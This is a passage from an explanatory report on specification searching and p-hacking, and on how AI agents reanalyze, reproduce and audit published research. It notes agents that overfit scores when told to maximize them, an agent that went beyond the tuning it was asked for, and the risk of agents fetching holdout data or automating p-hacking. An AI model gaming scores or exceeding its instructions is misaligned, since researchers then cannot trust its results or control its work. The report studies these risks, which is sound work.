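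The percentages can also make a paper look stronger or weaker than it is. Nearly half of the specifications for Paper J supported its conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened. Only 9% of the specifications for Paper B supported its conclusion, but the grid did not cover a second research design in the paper that gave much stronger evidence.

For a reader worried about selection, the most useful finding may be that five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance about robustness that their own data contradicted. One stated that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment assignment made no difference, but doing so left none of its main results significant. In another, only the published sample, out of several variants, gave a p-value below 0.05. A third had dropped a test that appeared in an earlier public version, and the agents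 found nothing when they reran it.

Gao and Xiao do not treat these patterns as proof of selective reporting. Authors may have good reasons that they never wrote down, and analyses can change at a reviewer's request or for lack of space.

### How much the verdict depends on the model

The two models reached the same overall conclusion on six of the ten papers. They gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both had listed.

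Three of the four disagreements, on Papers A, D and H, were about how to calculate p-values. For the first outcome in Paper D, one model's method made 78% of specifications significant, while the second model judged that there were too few treated units for any p-value to be informative. Gao and Xiao then asked the newer GPT-6 Astra to judge the options for these three papers. It endorsed none of the available methods for A and D, and agreed with the second model on H.

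The two models disagreed on Paper I because only the first model controlled for a trend that began before the treatment. It included that control in every specification. Support for the published conclusion was 10% with the control and 46% without it.

These cases suggest giving more weight to the direction of the estimates than to the share that are significant, since one decision about p-values can turn most of the estimates in a grid from significant to insignificant. Combining the lists of several models, as Gao and Xiao recommend, would help with missing options like the one in Paper I, but it would not settle which significance test is right.

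### A larger test on finance papers

In their later project on 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao used a similar process with a looser threshold. They counted a specification as supporting a claim if it had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. On average, 68% of specifications had the published sign, and 25% met both conditions. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both.

Caution is needed mainly because the agents could reproduce only 42% of the original estimates. They found the original data or code for 20 papers and had to rebuild the other papers' data from databases that had often changed since. When they failed to reproduce a result, their sample usually differed in size from the published one. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others, so imperfect reconstruction may explain much of the low overall average.

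Average support was 7% for the 16 papers that had reported no effect. If there were no effect, about 5% of specifications would pass the threshold in any given direction by chance. The process therefore does not seem to produce significant results where there is no effect, although 16 papers are too few to be sure.

Gao and Xiao also measured how support for the claims changed as the analysis departed from the original authors' choices. Among the reproduced claims, the authors' specification passed the threshold 81% of the time, using the p-value method that the agents had selected. Average support fell to 64% when one choice changed and to 47% when three or more did. This decline could occur because the authors picked a specification for its result, or because they knew their data well and made the best choice each time.

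Human reanalysts also disagree with published results. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five people independently reanalyzed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the published result within a set tolerance. This figure is not directly comparable to the 25% in finance, because the test compared the results themselves instead of counting signs and p-values.

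### Rerunning an analysis from its description

AI agents can also test how much a paper's description of its method leaves open. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they thought that was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the choices that specification left out did not change the conclusion.

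The test covered only one team. The dataset is also famous, so the agents' memory of its published findings may have pulled the new estimates toward the original. The agents also started from the team's main choices, so the test could not show whether a different specification would have given another answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on the published study behind the immigration question, asking Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 of its coefficients. When the agents had a description of the statistical model but not the code, they matched the sign and significance of more than 91% of the coefficients, but they rarely matched all the published numbers exactly. The original study left out four choices about how to build the sample, such as how to treat people who did not state their income in 1996. Making those choices differently changed the sample by up to about 1,000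 respondents per outcome. Once the agents had the original code, they reproduced every coefficient.

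## Recording the search and testing on unseen data

A map of alternative analyses can show that a result is unusual, but not how the author came to report it. Authors can avoid this problem by searching openly, recording every analysis they try, and testing the result they choose on data they didn't use in the search.

Suppose the school district randomly sets aside 1,000 of its 2,000 pupils as a *holdout*, data used only to test what the search found. The district runs all 729 specifications on the other 1,000 pupils, picks the most favorable, and tests it once on the holdout. Any luck that made this specification look favorable in the search is independent of the luck in the holdout. If tutoring does nothing and the specification is sound, the holdout will give a significant result 5% of the time, the same rate as a single test fixed in advance.

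This leaves the district with a smaller sample. If tutoring really adds 2.1 points, a test on all 2,000 pupils has about a 63% chance of detecting the effect, while a test on 1,000 has about a 36% chance. Testing on a holdout, like testing on next year's exam scores, doesn't remove lasting differences between specifications, such as the effect of leaving out family income.

### Why repeated looks wear out a holdout

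A holdout gives a fair test only as long as its data don't influence which specification is chosen. If the district tries its ten best specifications on the holdout and reports the one that does best, it is searching again, this time on the holdout. With a correlation of 0.9 between specifications, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 13%.

Analysts can correct for choosing the best of many results if they know every analysis that was tried. Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) tests whether the best of many forecasting models beats a benchmark by more than chance would explain. It resamples the data to estimate how well the best model would appear to perform by chance, allowing for overlap between the models. The calculation needs the full list of models, including the abandoned ones. If an author tried 729 models but lists only ten, the test will correct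 only for those ten.

The correction is harder when each result affects what the analyst tries next, because the list then depends on the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit the damage by counting how much the analyst has learned. After $k$ pass-or-fail answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, each of which could lead to a different next test. If any test fixed in advance has probability $\beta$ of misleading, the next one misleads with probability at most

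$$2^k\beta$$

After an analyst has seen five pass-or-fail answers from the holdout, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 3.2% for a test at the 0.001 level, and a test at the 0.05 level has no guaranteed limit. An analyst who stops at the first pass learns much less from the holdout, because they reach the sixth test only by failing the first five. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests is then enough to correct for the repeated testing. If the analyst sees exact estimates instead of passes and failures, the holdout becomes unreliable after fewer tests.

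AI agents can overfit in this way when they are told to maximize their scores at all costs. In an experiment in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents with that instruction could see their scores on one set of data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, those scores were more than 10% better than the scores on data the agents had not seen. The paper proposes giving a second agent only a short description of the winning method and the original training data. If the gain came from quirks of the data used for scoring, the second agent should fail to reproduce it.

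### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in 2015, let analysts consult a holdout many times by limiting what each answer reveals. Analysts can do what they like with the search data, but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a statistic, such as the accuracy of a rule for predicting which pupils will pass.
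2. The program calculates it on both the search data and the holdout, and compares the gap with a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the value from the search data, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
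5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. For a rule that is right for 72% of pupils in the search data and 70% in the holdout, the program returns 72%. A rule that scores 78% and 66% has probably fitted chance patterns, so the program returns something like 66.7% and reduces the remaining budget.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method of publishing statistics so that changing any one person's record would have almost no effect on how likely each possible result is. Analysts can learn about the group but almost nothing about individual records, so they cannot fit their analysis to the quirks of those records.

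To demonstrate the danger, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 records for the search and 10,000 for the holdout. Because the label was random, no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst took the 500 variables most correlated with the label, kept those that showed a similar correlation in the holdout, and combined them. The combined rule was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only about half the time on new data. Each variable kept had a small correlation with the label in the holdout by chance, and combining the variables added these correlations together.

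With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate of accuracy. In a second version, where 20 variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

The number of statistics that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that fail grows no faster than the square of that size. With ordinary reuse, according to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of adaptive checks grows only in proportion to the sample. The district can't work out from these growth rates how many checks 1,000 pupils would support. Dwork and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of their work, that the demonstration used looser settings than their proof requires. The answers could also be off by up to 4 percentage points, which would be too imprecise for many small effects.

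### A logged search at the Philadelphia Fed

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combined a complete log with a final holdout. Claude Code searched for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Its workspace had four main files:

- Written instructions set out the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 attempts.
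- One program contained the forecasting method, and the agent could edit only this file.
- A scoring program fixed the data and the measure of error.
- A log recorded the score of every attempt, a short description, and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

In each round, the agent changed the method, ran the scoring program, logged the result, and kept the change only if the score improved. Across three independent searches, the agent made 661 attempts and kept 149. The searches used data through 2016. Shin assembled the holdout, which covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had finished.

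The table shows each method's typical forecast error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average of up to six forecasters (earlier study) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Search 2 cut the error by 49% on the search data and 19% on the holdout. Most of the holdout gain came from a step that corrected for the latest forecast error. Search 3 had looked better than Search 1 but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. With only 36 quarters, none of the improvements was statistically significant. Search 3's ranking against the simple average is also uncertain because it did slightly better than that average when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources.

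Shin had told the agent to tune one particular method and not combine it with others, but also to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. The log also showed that all three searches eventually went beyond tuning. Shin could check automatically whether the agent had edited a forbidden file, but not whether a new method was still the kind he had asked for.

Shin points out that a language model may have been trained on information about the holdout period, even if the workspace contains no data from it. An agent with internet access could also download that data. The public archive includes the logs and final programs but not the full history of the code, so outsiders can read about most of the discarded attempts without being able to rerun them.

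This method suits forecasting because later events show which forecast was better. The district can't use later events to check directly whether it should control for family income. Shin warns that if the score were the p-value of the effect under study, the loop would amount to automated p-hacking.

### Publishing prompts, transcripts and every run

Few AI research systems leave a record this complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release execution records and the seeds that fix a program's random choices. Code alone doesn't show that a particular run produced the reported number.

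Bertran and colleagues propose that researchers publish the exact prompts behind an AI analysis, as they would code and data, along with results from many specifications. The prompt would show whether a user told the agent to find support for a hypothesis, and the full transcript would show whether the agent abandoned unwelcome results. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, reviewers detected selective reporting much better with logs than without them.

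Both disclosures cover only the sessions the author chooses to publish. Publishing every session would let readers see the whole distribution, but they would have to trust that none was missing.

### Searching in private and logging afterward

An author can search before the log begins, just as they can before preregistering. They could find the most favorable tutoring specification, then open a new session and tell the agent to count pupils with at least five tutoring sessions, leave out those who missed the exam, and control only for last year's score. The new log would show a precise request, one specification and one result, so it would look more careful than the log of an honest author who explored the data.

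A time stamp doesn't solve this, because it can't prove that no other record exists. A company that provides AI agents could certify how many sessions used a file, but an author could switch to another provider or run an open model at home.

Keeping the data on the data holder's servers is more effective. Researchers send in their programs, and the holder logs every run and returns the results. This requires a neutral holder and data that nobody can get elsewhere, as does releasing the outcome data only after registration.

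Metered access limits how much people can learn by searching the data, even if they are dishonest. The limit has to apply to the dataset as a whole, as Thresholdout's budget does, because ten colleagues with separate allowances could pool what they learn. But one careless or hostile user could then use up the budget for everyone, so someone would need to decide who may use it.

Testing on new data is the best protection against unreported searches of old data. It doesn't matter how many specifications the author tried beforehand, provided the author commits to one and reports its result on the new data. Collecting new data takes time and money, and researchers who can collect many samples cheaply could still report only the best result.

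A practical approach for the district would be to explore this year's data freely, publish one specification with its reasons, and have an outside body run it on next year's scores. Searching privately for a favorable specification would then help the author little, unless the search found one with a bias that would persist in the new data. Critics could look for such a bias in the published plan.

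### When a rival search helps the reader

Critics can now search as easily as authors can. If an enthusiast reports that tutoring adds 2.1 points, an opponent with the same data can run the same 729 specifications and report the least favorable result. Readers learn little more from these two selected results than the ends of the range. As with competing persuaders, they may ignore evidence that deserved some weight.

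Taking the midpoint of the two sides' estimates is reliable only under special conditions. Suppose the specifications are independent and their estimates are normally distributed around the truth. The two biases cancel on average if each side reports the most favorable of 100 estimates. But if the enthusiast tries 1,000 specifications and the opponent tries ten, the midpoint is too high by (3.24 − 1.54)/2, or 0.85 standard deviations, on average. The midpoint will also be wrong if most of the specifications share a bias.

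A rival analysis is more informative when it identifies the choice that changes the answer. If a critic reports that "the gain mostly disappears after controlling for family income," readers can judge whether that control is appropriate, which they couldn't do if the critic reported only "we found 0.3 points." A critic can also find an outright error or show that a result fails on new data.

If an opponent tries all 729 specifications and can't make the gain disappear, the result doesn't depend on a favorable choice among them. But an opponent who fails has little reason to publish, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried. The two sides could solve this by agreeing in advance on which specifications are acceptable and what result would change their minds, and by promising to publish whatever they find.

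Critics who all use the same AI model may also miss the same flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a panel of nine AI judges made such similar errors that it was worth about two independent votes. By the earlier formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

### Does AI help people check published work?

The largest randomized test found no benefit from adding AI to a human team, though it used models that are now far out of date. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science paper, find coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams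 had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data.

| Average outcome | People only | People with ChatGPT | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

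The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than the teams that used it. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. On average, all three groups missed about 85% of the errors that the organizers already knew about. Readers therefore can't assume that a reviewer will catch the mistakes in shared code.

Newer models do much better on their own. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyzed 180 published studies. It produced usable estimates for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. For 82 studies that people had also reanalyzed, the model reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the people.

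A model that agrees more with the published result isn't necessarily checking it better. The model received the original claim and usually the whole paper, so it may have followed the authors' choices. Across the 82 studies, its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. If an author had picked a result because it was persuasive, a model that followed the same choices could confirm it without finding the alternatives.

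AI seems more useful to critics when they direct it to look for problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Gao and Xiao's agents checked ten management papers and found that the data contradicted assurances about robustness in five. Neither project compared people using AI with people working alone, so Brodeur and colleagues' experiment still needs repeating with current agents.

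The table compares the main safeguards examined so far.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it needs | How someone can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing a specification after registering the plan | A specific plan, and someone to compare it with the paper | Search first and register the winner, or write a vague plan |
| Registered report | Also blocks journals from selecting papers by their results | Review before the results are known | Search existing data privately, or propose a biased specification |
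| Preregistering for the next language model | Choosing a prompt because it misleads a current model | Data labeled by a model, and a precise rule for which model to use | Search the texts for patterns that arose by chance |
| Multiverse analysis | Reporting only the most favorable specification | A justified list of options | Choose the list to suit the conclusion |
| Comparison with AI-generated analyses | Presenting an unusual result as typical | The data, and a varied set of sound analyses | Pick a favorable result that isn't extreme, or adjust the comparison set |
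| Correction for the number of tries | Mistaking the luckiest try for a real effect | A complete list of tries | Leave tries off the list |
| Published prompts and logs | Hiding attempts within a recorded session | Complete records, and someone to read them | Search in an unrecorded session |
| Holdout used once | Mistaking luck in the search data for a real effect | Enough data to divide, and strict control of access | Look early or often, or choose a specification with a lasting bias |
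| Reusable holdout | Fitting the analysis to the holdout through repeated checks | A large holdout that analysts can reach only through a program | Obtain a copy, or choose a specification with a lasting bias |
| Data holder's server | Searching the data privately | A neutral holder, and no copies elsewhere | Use a leaked copy or a closely related dataset |
| Fresh data | Benefiting from luck in data already searched | Time, money and a specification fixed in advance | Collect several samples and report one, or choose a specification with a lasting bias |
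| Rival analysis | Leaving a selected result unchallenged | Access to the data, and a critic who will publish any outcome | Withhold the data, or reply with another selected result |
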